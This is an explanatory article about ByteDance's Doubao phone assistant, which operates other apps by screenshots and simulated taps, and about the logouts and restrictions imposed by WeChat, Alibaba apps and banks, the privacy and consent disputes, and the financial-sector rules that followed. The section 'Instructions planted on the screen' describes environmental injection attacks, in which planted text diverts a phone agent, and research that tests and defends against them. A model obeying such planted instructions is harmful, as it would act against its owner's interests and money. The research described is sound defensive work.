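# ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant and its conflict with WeChat, Alipay and other Chinese apps

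## What the assistant was and how it operated a phone

The Doubao phone assistant is an AI assistant that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, builds into a phone's operating system with the manufacturer's permission. The owner asks for something aloud, and the software does it by reading images of the screen and simulating taps, swipes and typing in other companies' apps. This method, called screen automation, needs no interface from an app's developer, and the first version also worked without the developer's agreement. ByteDance released a preview on 1 December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a prototype phone from the manufacturer ZTE. Within days, WeChat, Alipay and other large apps were logging users out or restricting them, and the companies had not settled the dispute when a consumer phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale in September 2026.

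### The companies and the super apps

Doubao is the name of both ByteDance's large language model and its chatbot app, which Scientific American's *The Her Talking Phone May Have Arrived* ranked as the most popular in China. The phone assistant is separate software that uses the same family of models but has far more control over the device than the chatbot app does.

ZTE is best known for telecommunications equipment. Its phone brand, Nubia, is small enough that the market-research firm IDC counts the brand's sales under "others", according to Huxiu's commentary on the partnership, *豆包正在制造它的“魂器”，中兴是第一个* (2026).

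WeChat and Alipay are super apps, much bigger than their nearest Western equivalents. A super app combines many services, including payments and small programs from other companies. Tencent's WeChat offers messaging, bookings, payments and shopping, while Alipay, which is affiliated with Alibaba, began as a payment service. Sacks (2026), in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy*, compares a super app to an operating system, since Chinese developers build for WeChat or Alipay much as developers elsewhere build for Windows or Android. She also calls both apps walled gardens, whose owners keep traffic and data inside and seldom let outside services connect. If two friends agree on dinner in a WeChat chat, for example, an assistant needs access to that chat to book the table.

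### The December 2025 preview

Lv, Li and Zheng reported in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that ByteDance and ZTE presented the M153, priced at 3,499 yuan (about US$495), as an engineering prototype for developers and people in the industry. Buyers first had to apply for an invitation code. Reports disagree on the size of the first batch. Wallstreetcn's *With an initial stock of 500,000 units* (2025) put it at 500,000 on launch day, whereas Chongqing Shangbao's *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025) and, half a year later, Huxiu both put it at about 30,000, which fits an invitation-only prototype much better.

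The phones sold out immediately. Resellers mostly asked between 4,000 and 4,999 yuan. *Doubao AI Phone Becomes Unexpected Hit in China* (Zhu, 2025) reports short-term rentals at around 100 yuan a day.

ByteDance's demonstration video showed what people were paying for. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) lists the apps the assistant could operate: the shopping platforms Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, the review and lifestyle apps Dianping and Xiaohongshu, the travel site Trip.com, and ByteDance's own products. The assistant could compare an item's price across several shops and order the cheapest, book a restaurant, download files in batches, track parcels and answer messages.

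ByteDance said from the start that it did not plan to develop its own phone. Xiao's *ByteDance tests AI phone OS ambitions with Doubao assistant on ZTE prototype* describes the M153 as a testing platform. ByteDance was negotiating with several manufacturers to put the assistant on their models too.

### Why ByteDance needed a phone maker

Android runs each app in a sandbox, a closed space with its own data. Peng Gen, who manages a Beijing information-security firm, told Chinese reporters that this means Taobao cannot read JD.com's data and WeChat cannot see what is in Alipay. An ordinary app also cannot press another app's buttons. Android does have permissions that lift these limits, but the important ones are "signature" permissions, which the operating system grants only to software signed with the same cryptographic key as the system itself. The manufacturer holds that key, so ByteDance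 could not have shipped this product as a download, however good its model was.

ByteDance tried the big manufacturers first. According to Huxiu, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were willing to exchange model capabilities or take a self-contained module such as a Doubao keyboard, but all refused to hand over the system-level entry point. They have their own assistants and models, and they also have a commercial reason to refuse. An assistant that acts across apps influences which shop or taxi service gets the order, so a manufacturer that gives up that role loses control over where its users' business goes. Caixin Global reported concerns about data security as well as competition. The refusal may not be permanent, since Huxiu also cites reports that OPPO, vivo and Honor had not ruled out working with ByteDance in some form.

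ZTE had less to protect, because its Nubia brand sold few phones and could not easily have afforded to develop a competitive AI model of its own. Ni Fei, who heads ZTE's phone business, likened the partnership to "iPhone + ChatGPT".

According to the two companies, Doubao led the definition and experience of the assistant, while Nubia led hardware engineering. Qi Yingnan of the research firm Counterpoint described the split a little differently in Chongqing Shangbao, saying that ZTE developed the underlying operating system and ByteDance the layer that users deal with, so ZTE had in effect tailored a system to Doubao. The owner would hardly have noticed ZTE's role, since setting up a new M153 called for a Doubao account instead of the usual manufacturer's account, the interface was called Obric UI, and the wake phrase was "Doubao Doubao".

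### One order, step by step

To order an iced coffee, for example, the owner presses a side button, says the wake phrase or uses ByteDance's Ola Friend earphones, then says which drink she wants and from where. If the phone is locked, she must authenticate herself before the assistant does anything sensitive.

The assistant opens the coffee chain's app, takes a screenshot and sends it to a large model on ByteDance's servers. The model has to identify what is on the screen, such as a search box, a menu or an advertisement partly covering both, and return the next action, such as tapping the search box. The phone then injects a simulated tap at that spot, and the app responds to the touch event by showing a new page. The assistant takes another screenshot and the process repeats for the cup size, the amount of ice and the delivery address. Because each decision is based on a new screenshot,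 the assistant does not depend on a fixed script of button positions, which would break whenever the coffee chain redesigned its menu.

At the checkout the loop stops and the owner pays. ByteDance's descriptions of this last step are not quite identical. Its team said on the social network Weibo that the assistant would not perform payments or identity checks on a user's behalf, according to Lv and colleagues. Caixin Global's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* has the company requiring manual confirmation for final payments. In its privacy and security white paper, which Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025) gives in English translation, ByteDance lists six kinds of high-risk operation that need a second confirmation before they can go ahead:

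- permissions and privacy settings
- financial transactions
- control of the system and device
- operations with legal or compliance requirements
- irreversible actions
- health and medical data

Letting the assistant pay once the user confirms is a weaker safeguard than requiring the user to make the payment. The public descriptions leave some doubt about which applied in each case.

ByteDance chose a cloud model to operate apps, so the assistant had to contact a server at every step, a known drawback of this design. According to *CORE* (Fan, Niu et al., 2025), cloud models complete more tasks than models that run on the phone, which keep the screen private, but they require uploading the full interface at each step, including much that is irrelevant to the task.

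Phala connects the assistant with UI-TARS-2, a ByteDance research model that works by clicking, typing and scrolling and was trained partly by reinforcement learning on long sequences of actions. The connection is plausible, but Phala added it to the translation, and it does not come from ByteDance. According to *Inside the AI Phone*, Sohu Tech Products' summary of a video teardown, a component called "autoaction" injects the taps, and tasks run on a virtual screen in the background, which would leave the visible screen free for the owner.

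### Three routes into another company's app

An assistant can also order a coffee without automating the screen if the coffee chain publishes an interface with functions for listing drinks and placing an order. The assistant then sends a structured request to that interface. A common format for such connections is the Model Context Protocol, which the American AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Sacks notes that the Chinese mapping service Gaode and ByteDance's office suite Feishu support it and that Meituan, a large platform for local services, does not. The developer decides which functions exist and who may call them, and an assistant cannot use an app this way if its developer publishes no interface.

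An accessibility service gets around that. Google made this Android feature for people with disabilities, and Android Developers' *AccessibilityService* restricts it to that purpose. Such a service can retrieve the contents of a window as a tree of elements, including its buttons and text fields, and can perform gestures on the touch screen. The user is supposed to switch it on explicitly in the settings. But Sacks reports on a Chinese study of six phones with AI agents, by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, in which assistants enabled accessibility permissions without notifying users and could see card passwords and chat logs. Some phones switched the feature off after the task, while others left it on after hailing a taxi.

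The M153 took the third route, system permissions from the manufacturer. The best known is INJECT_EVENTS, which press accounts have often described wrongly. Lv and colleagues, citing industry technicians, wrote that it lets the assistant read the screen as well as simulate clicks. Chongqing Shangbao made the same claim and reported that the permission is nicknamed the "hand of God" in the Android world.

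The Android Open Source Project's *Validate platform defined permissions are not altered* lists INJECT_EVENTS as a permission that allows software to inject key presses and touches into the event stream and "deliver them to ANY window". In that version of Android, an app without the permission could send such events only to its own windows. A later change to the source code, Pradhan's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission*, made the permission necessary for injecting any input event. Neither text says the permission lets an app see the screen.

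Reading the screen requires different permissions from tapping it. READ_FRAME_BUFFER covers screenshots, CAPTURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT covers video of the screen, and CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT extends video capture to protected content. Since Android 10, only apps with signature permissions can capture the screen without the user's consent, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Restricted screen reading*. A manufacturer could therefore, in principle, give an assistant one ability without the other. This matters for the dispute that followed because apps' fraud checks mostly concern who is tapping, while privacy complaints mostly concern who is reading the screen.

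Developers' only defence against an assistant reading the screen is to mark a window as secure, which makes Android blank it in screenshots and on ordinary virtual screens. Banks do this with password keyboards. The maker of the teardown video claimed that the assistant read image data straight from the graphics buffer and could capture even protected pages. ByteDance rejected this on 13 December, saying that the assistant uses the system's native screenshot interface, respects the secure marking and cannot capture a bank's keyboard. GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025) carried the statement in machine translation.

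An Android developer's explainer, *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*, lists the permission for protected content among those the assistant uses. Android also requires this permission for creating a virtual screen that can display secure windows, so an assistant working on a background screen could use it without copying anything protected. The permission alone therefore does not refute ByteDance, and only an examination of the assistant's behaviour would show whether it copied protected content.

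### ByteDance's account of the data

Public information about what happens to the screenshots comes mainly from ByteDance itself, in the white paper and its December 2025 statements. Critics doubted parts of this account almost immediately.

ByteDance says screen capture begins only when the user gives an instruction. Some models run on the phone and handle highly sensitive material there. One extracts text from local images, another helps to search the user's data, and a larger one interprets photos and videos and summarises text. Screenshots used to operate apps go to the cloud. The phone and the server first verify each other's identity and agree on a one-time encryption key, and the company says it destroys both the key and the data once the model has finished. A pseudonym replaces the user's account and device numbers. Software also masks details that directly identify a person before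 the request reaches the model, which ByteDance says reduces "the possibility of user-information exposure".

ByteDance says it does not keep the screenshots in the cloud after a task, but the white paper provides for keeping "necessary interaction data" in encrypted form and deleting it when it expires.

The company said without qualification in its December statement that it does not train its models on screen content or the record of operations. The white paper is slightly less definite. One passage rules out training on sensitive user data altogether, while another says that such information "is not used for model training by default", and a setting or a later policy could change that default.

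ByteDance writes that key cloud services run in confidential-computing containers, which isolate data from the rest of the server. But it says it was still building remote attestation, which would let a phone verify what software a server is running.

The assistant also has an optional feature called Global Memory, which records what happens on the phone so that the owner can ask about it later. Scientific American gives the example of an owner asking which seat she had on last week's train. ByteDance says the feature is off until the user consents, is used only for viewing memories and suggesting replies, and does not supply data for training. An indicator in the status bar shows when it is recording. The owner can choose which apps it covers, set times and places where it stops recording, delete entries, or tell it in plain language to leave something out. Viewing the records requires the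 lock-screen password. The phone processes and stores the memories itself when it can and otherwise sends the data to the cloud, where ByteDance says it deletes the copy immediately after use.

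## December 2025: apps log users out and ByteDance withdraws functions

The problems started on the evening of 2 December, a day after the preview came out. Several M153 owners wrote on social media that WeChat had logged them out when they used the assistant in it, and some could not log back in. Over the following week, users reported similar problems with shopping, banking, payment and gaming apps.

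Press accounts often called all of this a "block", which can mean several things. An app can block the device, so that nobody can log in from an M153 even by hand. It can restrict the account, and that restriction may still apply when the user switches to another phone. Or it can stop only the automation and let the owner keep using the app by hand. The apps seem to have differed in which of these they did, and most of the evidence comes from users' posts and informal tests, because the app companies said very little.

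### WeChat, 2 and 3 December

WeChat showed a message about "an abnormality in the login environment" and then logged users out, according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025). An early First Financial News report, carried by the brokerage site Webull, adds that WeChat told users to switch to another device. One user in the report logged in with a different account, but WeChat ended that session too when she transferred her chat history. Logging in again restored WeChat for a while, but by then the assistant's WeChat tasks had stopped working.

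The phone itself was a factor, but WeChat was also restricting accounts. ByteDance said on 3 December that WeChat was gradually unblocking accounts it had barred from logging in on the M153. This wording suggests that WeChat had blocked the accounts only on this phone, rather than freezing them entirely. China Daily, again citing users' posts, reported frozen accounts but did not say which apps had frozen them.

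The only reply from an app's side came from WeChat's. Chongqing Shangbao quotes a person connected with WeChat as saying that there had been no special action and that users had perhaps triggered existing security risk controls, which are automatic checks for fraud, bots and tampered devices. Unnamed sources told the financial news service 智通財經 (2025) that the logouts had nothing to do with commercial competition. Li and colleagues attribute much the same reply to WeChat itself. None of these accounts identifies a spokesperson or the check that the phone had set off.

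### How a logout can happen without a ban

WeChat's explanation is technically plausible. Apps with hundreds of millions of users rely on software to check logins for signs of abuse, such as an unfamiliar device, a modified operating system or touches that do not seem to come from a finger. If enough of these signs appear, the software can require verification, end the session or suspend the account.

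The M153 could easily have looked suspicious to such a system because it was a new model with an unusual version of Android, and its system software injected simulated taps into other apps. Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025) points out that, to WeChat, this closely resembles the cheating plug-ins and grey-market tools that open accounts in bulk and post advertisements. WeChat's service agreement prohibits automated operation, as well as logging in through software or systems that Tencent has not developed or authorised. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) also attributes the warnings and logouts to the assistant's imitation of human taps. A rule that Tencent wrote years ago against click farms could therefore have caught the M153 on its second day, before anyone at the company had decided anything about ByteDance.

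The temporary recoveries fit this explanation fairly well, since a flat ban on the phone model would presumably have blocked a renewed login at once. But a new rule aimed at the assistant could have produced the same pattern if it checked for injected taps rather than the phone model. The two explanations differ in when and why Tencent wrote the rule, which outsiders cannot learn from a phone's screen because the user would see the same message in both cases.

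Tencent may also have noticed that an old rule was catching the M153 and left it in place, which would fall between an accident and a targeted ban. It could have exempted a known phone from a known manufacturer, but not doing so would still literally have been "no special action".

Xiaomi's assistant, Super Xiao Ai, could operate most mainstream apps, including Taobao and Meituan, but not WeChat, according to Goldman Sachs research summarised by Wallstreetcn. This is some evidence that WeChat was not singling out ByteDance. It also makes Taobao's behaviour look more selective, since Taobao worked with Xiaomi's assistant but not with ByteDance's. However, Xiaomi may have used a different technical method, in which case its assistant might never have triggered the same checks.

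### Taobao and other shopping apps

Taobao's restrictions came after WeChat's. Chongqing Shangbao reports that while the assistant was in use, Taobao crashed, logged users out and repeatedly prompted them to prove they were human. This suggests Taobao was reacting to the automation, though a forced logout also interrupts the phone's owner.

Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reports that by 6 December four Alibaba apps were refusing logins from the M153 even when the owner opened them by hand, which would be a block on the device itself. The apps were Taobao, Taobao Flash, the second-hand marketplace Idle Fish and the ticket seller Damai. Each showed a notice that the login had failed. Pandaily bases this on "tests" but does not say who ran them or on how many phones.

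Chen Tang, a 21-year-old freelancer with an M153, gave a different account, telling the South China Morning Post that the assistant could no longer operate Taobao, Alipay, the food-delivery app Ele.me or Alibaba's competitor Pinduoduo. According to Webull's *Why TikTok Owner's AI Phone Is Making China's Apps Nervous*, which relayed the interview on 10 December, users could still log in to these apps by hand, but their accounts faced restrictions if Doubao controlled them.

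The two accounts of Taobao cannot both be true of every M153 at the same time. Alibaba may have relaxed a block between 6 and 10 December, or it may have assessed each phone by its history, so that Taobao refused a phone on which the assistant had already been active and accepted another. None of these accounts quotes Alibaba, and the report of a block on the whole model comes from unnamed testers. The evidence that Taobao acted against the automation is stronger, because several sources describe it independently.

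### Alipay

The December evidence about Alipay is much less definite than later accounts. Sacks wrote in March 2026 that Taobao and Alipay blocked the phone. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's 19 December article lists Alipay among the apps that restricted the phone. Singapore Polytechnic mentions only "prompts" from Alipay, which are much milder than a block. The only identifiable user, Chen, was talking about four apps together when he mentioned restricted accounts.

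On 5 December ByteDance suspended the assistant's ability to operate internet payment apps, and Alipay is one of the two largest in China. An owner who found a few days later that the assistant would not operate Alipay might therefore have run into ByteDance's restriction rather than one imposed by Alipay.

Alipay probably restricted some accounts when the assistant was operating them. There is no good evidence that it blocked the phone itself, and Chen said that logging in by hand still worked, which suggests it did not. None of these reports includes a statement from Alipay about what it did or why.

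### The banks

Li and colleagues reported that customers of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank saw pop-up warnings asking them to turn the assistant off before continuing. Chongqing Shangbao also lists China Merchants Bank. It reports that the banks' apps told customers they could not use the app while the phone was recording its screen or in a similar state, which probably triggered the warnings.

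This condition applied to using the app, not to the account or the M153 itself, so a customer who switched the assistant off should have been able to continue by hand. Wallstreetcn goes further, reporting that risk controls in bank apps blocked login and payment attempts, but it does not say whether the blocking continued once the assistant was off.

The evidence here is again users' reports, although the pop-up was at least the bank's own text. Pandaily says that the warnings told users to disable "the Doubao AI assistant" and that the banks had stepped up their monitoring of AI assistants. If the pop-up did name Doubao, it must have been written after the launch, in response to this product in particular. But the name may only be the reporter's paraphrase, and a general warning about screen recording could have been in the app for years.

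### 3 December: ByteDance gives up WeChat

In its first public response, on 3 December, ByteDance said that the user grants permission for simulated taps, has to start an operation manually and can interrupt it, according to a summary on the technology site DoNews.

That evening the Doubao team published a longer statement. The team said that after feedback from users it had removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, and it advised people whose accounts were still locked to wait and try again. It denied any hacking. It acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS, which allows simulated taps, is a system-level permission, but said that AI assistants across the industry needed it, or a similar accessibility permission, to work across apps. The team also said that ByteDance had disclosed INJECT_EVENTS in the product's list of permissions and used it only with the user's authorisation.

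ByteDance built this authorisation step into its own product because Android grants signature permissions without prompting the owner. The owner can still give real consent, but she depends on ByteDance to ask for it properly.

Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, defended the product on Weibo. 心月 (2025), in *字节跳动李亮:AI手机助手的本质是机主授权*, reports that he reposted the statement and rejected talk of "intrusion" and of exceeding authority. On 8 December he gave the example of ordering a taxi, for which the assistant needs the phone's location, a taxi app, a map, traffic information and a means of payment. In his view, the owner has simply authorised a helper to use them. He compared this with a navigation app, which has to read the phone's location, and argued that there is no violation of privacy if the user has agreed.

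ByteDance did not claim that Tencent had agreed to anything. Withdrawing the function removed the most likely cause of further logouts, but it also made WeChat's explanation harder to test. If WeChat accounts stayed online after 3 December, nobody outside the companies could tell whether that was because the suspicious taps had stopped or because Tencent had eased a restriction.

### 5 December: rewards, finance and games

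Two days later, ByteDance announced "standardized adjustments" to how the assistant operates phones. It named three areas and did not rule out others.

ByteDance placed restrictions on using the assistant to collect points and rewards automatically. Many Chinese apps give users small rewards for checking in or completing tasks, and the assistant could collect them all day unattended. According to Webull, ByteDance imposed the restrictions to protect incentives meant for active human users.

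The biggest loss was in finance. China Daily describes a further limit on operating banking and payment apps, but PANews' *Doubao Mobile issued a statement regarding adjustments to its AI-powered phone operation* (2025) gives a fuller version, in which the assistant would temporarily stop operating such apps altogether because users' money was at stake. ByteDance noted that sensitive operations already required the user's authorisation, but said it was suspending the function anyway "as a precaution". Two days earlier, its main defence had been that users consented, and it was now accepting, at least for the time being, that consent was not enough to justify automation in a bank's app.

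ByteDance suspended the assistant in some competitive games to keep them fair. Pandaily reported around the same time that Tencent's Honor of Kings could detect attempts at AI control and that phone owners had to start the game by hand. This was milder than the logouts that followed in 2026. As with Alipay, it is hard to know how much of the restriction Tencent was responsible for, because ByteDance had just imposed its own limit.

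Besides making concessions, ByteDance said in the statement that it was talking to app makers and wanted "clearer and more predictable rules", as TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) also reported. It asked the industry to avoid a one-size-fits-all approach that would deny users their legitimate right to use AI. Neither China Daily nor TMTPost mentions a legal basis for this right. The claim strengthened ByteDance's bargaining position, because it meant that an app refusing the assistant was refusing its own customer as well as a competitor.

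The three areas did not include ordinary shopping. ByteDance had not announced that the assistant would stop comparing prices on Taobao, one of the main attractions of its demonstration video, so the new limits can explain the failures in Alipay but not those on Taobao.

### What still worked, and the return to sale

Soon after 5 December, the assistant could still operate only a few large apps, including Meituan and ByteDance's own Douyin, according to Gizmochina's *ByteDance’s Agentic AI Smartphone Faces Major Pushback Across China*. In a test on 16 December, it failed to operate Meituan. If Chen's experience was typical, owners could still use many of the affected apps by hand.

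Demand for the phone continued despite the logouts and withdrawn functions. Wallstreetcn reported that resellers had pushed the price to nearly 7,000 yuan, about twice the official price. On 16 December ZTE's online shop reopened the waiting list for invitation codes, or "F-codes". According to PANews' *Doubao AI phones have resumed sales* (2025), places were limited and ZTE had no plans to expand production. Priority went to enthusiasts who had not bought an M153 before, and anyone who had cancelled an order or returned a phone could not apply again. ZTE would choose who on the list received a code based on their answers to a questionnaire.

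## The dispute over security, consent and competition, December 2025 to August 2026

By mid-December 2025 ByteDance had withdrawn the functions that caused the most trouble, but critics also objected to the assistant's basic design. It sent screenshots to ByteDance's servers and acted inside apps whose developers had never agreed to it. Some of the loudest critics competed with ByteDance, so their motives became part of the dispute.

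### Private screens on ByteDance's servers

In a video that spread widely in China, a user found a bank balance visible on the Doubao phone and on other devices logged in to Doubao. According to Sacks, other users then experimented and posted similar results on Xiaohongshu, involving card balances, unpaid bills, digital-yuan wallets and investment accounts. The original video has disappeared, but a screen recording remains on Xiaohongshu.

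All the devices in the video were logged in to the same user's Doubao account, so Doubao most likely synced the record of the task, including the balance, to the user's other devices. The balance had almost certainly left the phone, and a server had kept it long enough for a second device to fetch it. The video does not show that a stranger could see the balance, or that ByteDance trained a model on it.

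An industry expert told the Southern Metropolis Daily that the cloud processes task data without storing it, and that each new task overwrites the last. This seems to contradict the video, unless the expert meant only the screenshots the model works from and not the record of the conversation. ByteDance's white paper allowed the company to keep "necessary interaction data" for a time, which might cover such a record, though a user who had heard that nothing was stored would not have expected this.

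Huxiu reports that Tencent's chief, Pony Ma, told an internal meeting that sending users' screens to the cloud was extremely unsafe. Ma was criticizing a competitor's product, but he described the mechanism correctly, since the assistant uploaded a screenshot at every step. ByteDance responded by describing its encryption and deletion practices, which users largely had to take on trust because a phone could not yet verify what the servers were running.

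A manager at a city bank in eastern China later told China News Jingwei, in *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026), that screen capture also picks up whatever is showing, including pop-up messages, notifications and private chats unrelated to the task. Some of that information belongs to other people. A friend whose message appears while the assistant is ordering coffee has not consented to the capture, even if the phone's owner has.

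One proposal in the Chinese debate would require phones to process chat logs, photo albums and other sensitive material locally. That would address most of Ma's objection, but it would also make the assistant less capable, at least for a while, because models small enough to run on a phone complete fewer tasks than cloud models.

### The Nanfang test of six phones

ByteDance had said in December that assistants across the industry needed similar permissions. A study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank affiliated with the media group Southern Finance Omnimedia, gives this claim some support. The institute evaluated six phones running AI agents and interviewed manufacturers, engineers and legal scholars. The study's main finding was the silent use of accessibility permissions.

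The privacy experts the institute interviewed said a phone should ask for consent before the feature comes on and should have a switch that lets the owner see and control the access. The institute called the situation on the phones it reviewed "rather chaotic".

Sacks does not name the six phones, so the study's findings can't be assumed to apply to the M153, which in any case relied on system permissions from ZTE. The study weakens the idea that ByteDance had broken a rule that everyone else was following. It also weakens ByteDance's main defence, that users had consented, because several assistants evidently were not asking for consent.

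### Instructions planted on the screen

An assistant that reads the screen may also treat an instruction in a message, a product description or a fake dialog box as part of its task. Security researchers call this an environmental injection attack. The attacker only needs to get text onto the screen, and does not have to break into the phone or see the owner's request.

Jin, Wang and colleagues explain in *Mobile Probe* (2026) that phone agents have no reliable built-in way to tell an app's real interface from planted content. They built 83 test attacks across 12 apps and tried them on three types of agent in an Android emulator. More than half of the attacks involved tasks that ran across several apps, the kind of work ByteDance advertised.

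Earlier tests put the malicious text in one fixed place, so an agent that happened to take another route never saw it and was counted as safe. Jin and colleagues chose the place after watching the agent's route, and their attacks succeeded more often than hand-written ones. They did not test the Doubao phone assistant, so its failure rate is unknown, but their result is a reason to distrust any simple assurance that an assistant has passed a security test.

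ByteDance's main protection here was the second confirmation for high-risk operations. This would stop a diverted payment if the owner read the prompt properly. It would be less effective against a bad decision made several steps earlier, such as choosing the wrong shop, because the order on the final screen would look normal.

In a security analysis that uses the Doubao phone assistant as its case study, Zou and colleagues propose a different design called Aura. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Aura has a System Agent with the highest privileges and a separate, sandboxed App Agent for each app. An Agent Kernel sits between them and controls which permissions each agent gets. The design addresses malicious input, permissions that leak from one app to another, and corrupted memory that affects everything the agent does later.

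The Doubao assistant had much less separation, since it looked at one app after another during a task. A sentence planted in a shopping app could in principle influence what the assistant did next in a messaging app. With Aura, the agent that read the sentence would have no access to the messages. Corrupted memory would be a risk for an assistant with a feature like Global Memory, although ByteDance's stated limits on its use of those records would reduce the damage.

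### Who has to agree

ByteDance maintained that the user's authorisation was enough. ZTE had in effect also agreed by granting the system permissions. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, said he was surprised that ZTE had done this without app developers' consent.

Chinese lawyers call the developers' demand "dual authorisation", meaning that the app must agree as well as the user. Ning (2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, reported in early September on a seminar about it at Fudan University's law school. Zhai Wei of the East China University of Political Science and Law argued that today's agents have too little autonomy to be more than tools. In Zhai's view, a user who sends one into an app to fetch her own data is carrying out her own will, and Chinese data portability law supports her right to do so. Qu Ran of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences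 added that a consumer's right to choose covers comparing and filtering products as well as the final purchase, so an app should not forbid a tool merely because it uses AI.

The speakers also discussed an American case over Perplexity's Comet browser, which takes screenshots, sends them to a server and can search, compare and order on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers, and obtained a preliminary injunction, which a federal appeals court lifted. Liang Chenying, a lecturer at a police university in Shanghai who spoke at the seminar, said the court reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with Perplexity's agent as her tool. This is the closest a court has come to endorsing ByteDance's argument, but the case was sent back for further proceedings, and the court's reading of an American law is not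 binding in China.

Ning reports a rough consensus that apps should not demand a second authorisation for everyday errands, but that payments and similarly sensitive operations justify an extra safeguard. None of the speakers quoted represented a bank or a large app platform, which weakens the consensus. The consensus also does not cover what happens when something goes wrong.

### A transfer to the wrong person

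Suppose a phone owner asks an assistant to send 5,000 yuan in rent to her landlord, Wang Li, and her banking app has two payees with that name. The assistant picks the wrong one, a former colleague. The app displays the name and the amount, which both look right, so the owner confirms the payment with a face scan and the money goes to the colleague.

The bank received a properly authenticated order from the customer's usual phone. ByteDance can point out that the customer confirmed the payment, and ZTE can note that it only supplied the permission. The customer can reply that she gave the right instruction and the software entered the wrong recipient. The bank can say that it never agreed to let outside software fill in its forms.

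If the assistant also pressed the confirm button, the user would have a much stronger claim but might have trouble proving it because, according to Sacks, banks could not distinguish the assistant's actions from the user's. This is why Chi Cheng, a lawyer who spoke at Fudan, wanted agent makers to keep complete operation logs. He would let agents book tickets and look up information, but would have users handle anything involving assets or identity themselves, or at least confirm it separately.

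A Renmin University scholar proposed a rule that would settle part of this. If an agent acts on a person's instructions and communicates her intention to someone else, the law would treat the communication as her own. The transfer would stand, the bank would probably not be liable, and the owner would have to make her claim against the colleague or ByteDance. But the scholar also suggested an exception for major personal or property interests, and it is unclear whether a month's rent would qualify. Li Shigang of Fudan objected that people would disagree widely about which interests count as major, and that the rule must also specify the legal effect of the exception, since somebody else has to bear the loss if the order no longer counts as the owner's.

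For the M153 this was hypothetical after 5 December, when ByteDance suspended the assistant's operation of banking and payment apps, but it still explains why banks were warier than coffee chains. Liu Xingliang, head of the DCCI internet research institute, told China News Jingwei that users can redo a mistaken tap in most apps, whereas a transfer or share trade is often hard to recall in time. Wang Pengbo, a financial analyst, considered it rational for banks to refuse as long as they had no established way to divide responsibility with an outside agent.

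Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University wants standards, possibly mandatory ones, that would have the assistant detect risky operations and hand control back to the user. The data-law scholar Wang Yuan is more doubtful about consent in general. An agent decides each step as it goes, so nobody can say in advance exactly what information it will need or for what purpose. He suggests consent that users can adjust as circumstances change, along with automatic deletion and stronger anonymisation. He also warns that a stream of pop-up requests would annoy users and become ineffective. ByteDance's confirmations have the same weakness, and the owner who approved the wrong Wang Li had seen one.

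### The financial sector's rule

By March 2026 a financial technology industry alliance had published recommendations on agents in response to the controversy. On 24 August China's state-backed payment association, under the central bank's guidance, issued a convention on payments by AI agents. Caixin Global's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) describes it as the country's first industry guidelines for such payments. The convention introduced a "know your agent" mechanism meant to reduce risks such as unauthorised transactions.

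A separate standard on the security of agents in finance, quoted in Huxiu's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), prohibits a third-party agent on a phone from using system permissions to read or operate a financial app's interface automatically without the financial institution's authorisation. The user's consent alone would not be enough. The wording fits the M153 closely because it names system permissions and covers reading as well as tapping.

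Huxiu's column of 16 September says the standard came out "recently" but gives no date or issuing body. It lists the drafters as Postal Savings Bank, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China UnionPay, Ant, Huawei, Tencent Cloud and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The columnist sees ByteDance as hypocritical because it helped write a rule requiring permission in advance, yet its own new rules for the phone in September let the assistant into any app that had not opted out.

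The charge is partly fair. ByteDance had already stopped its assistant from operating financial apps in December, so it could support the standard without contradicting itself about banks, and the Fudan speakers made a similar exception for payments. But arguing that an app's consent is irrelevant in principle is harder when part of the company has endorsed a rule that depends on that consent.

The standard is a "group standard", which in China is voluntary. The Beijing Fintech Industry Alliance's rules for managing such standards, *团体标准管理办法*, define them as standards that members and the public adopt by choice. Breaking one is therefore not in itself illegal, although a bank could write the same requirement into its contracts and a regulator could later make it compulsory. The alliance and 15 institutions, including several of the largest state banks, later issued a joint appeal against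 unauthorised screen reading and simulated taps, which Yicai's *北京金融科技产业联盟联合15家机构发起倡议* (2026) reported on 30 October. The appeal suggests that the standard had not settled the matter.

### Protecting users or protecting traffic

Unlike banks, many of the other apps make most of their money from advertising. Varakantham warned that agents would reduce the time people spend in apps and so threaten the apps' advertising revenue. An assistant looking for the cheapest kettle could ignore sponsored listings, livestreams and recommendations. Taobao might still get the sale, but Doubao would have decided which shops the customer considered. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake" and might want all of it.

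Tencent had fought over access to WeChat before. In 2017 Honor, then a Huawei brand, sold a phone called the Honor Magic that could suggest restaurants based on the owner's WeChat conversations. Tencent reported Huawei to regulators for violating privacy. In 2020 it blocked links from ByteDance's office suite Feishu and Alibaba's competing DingTalk, again citing privacy, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's December article.

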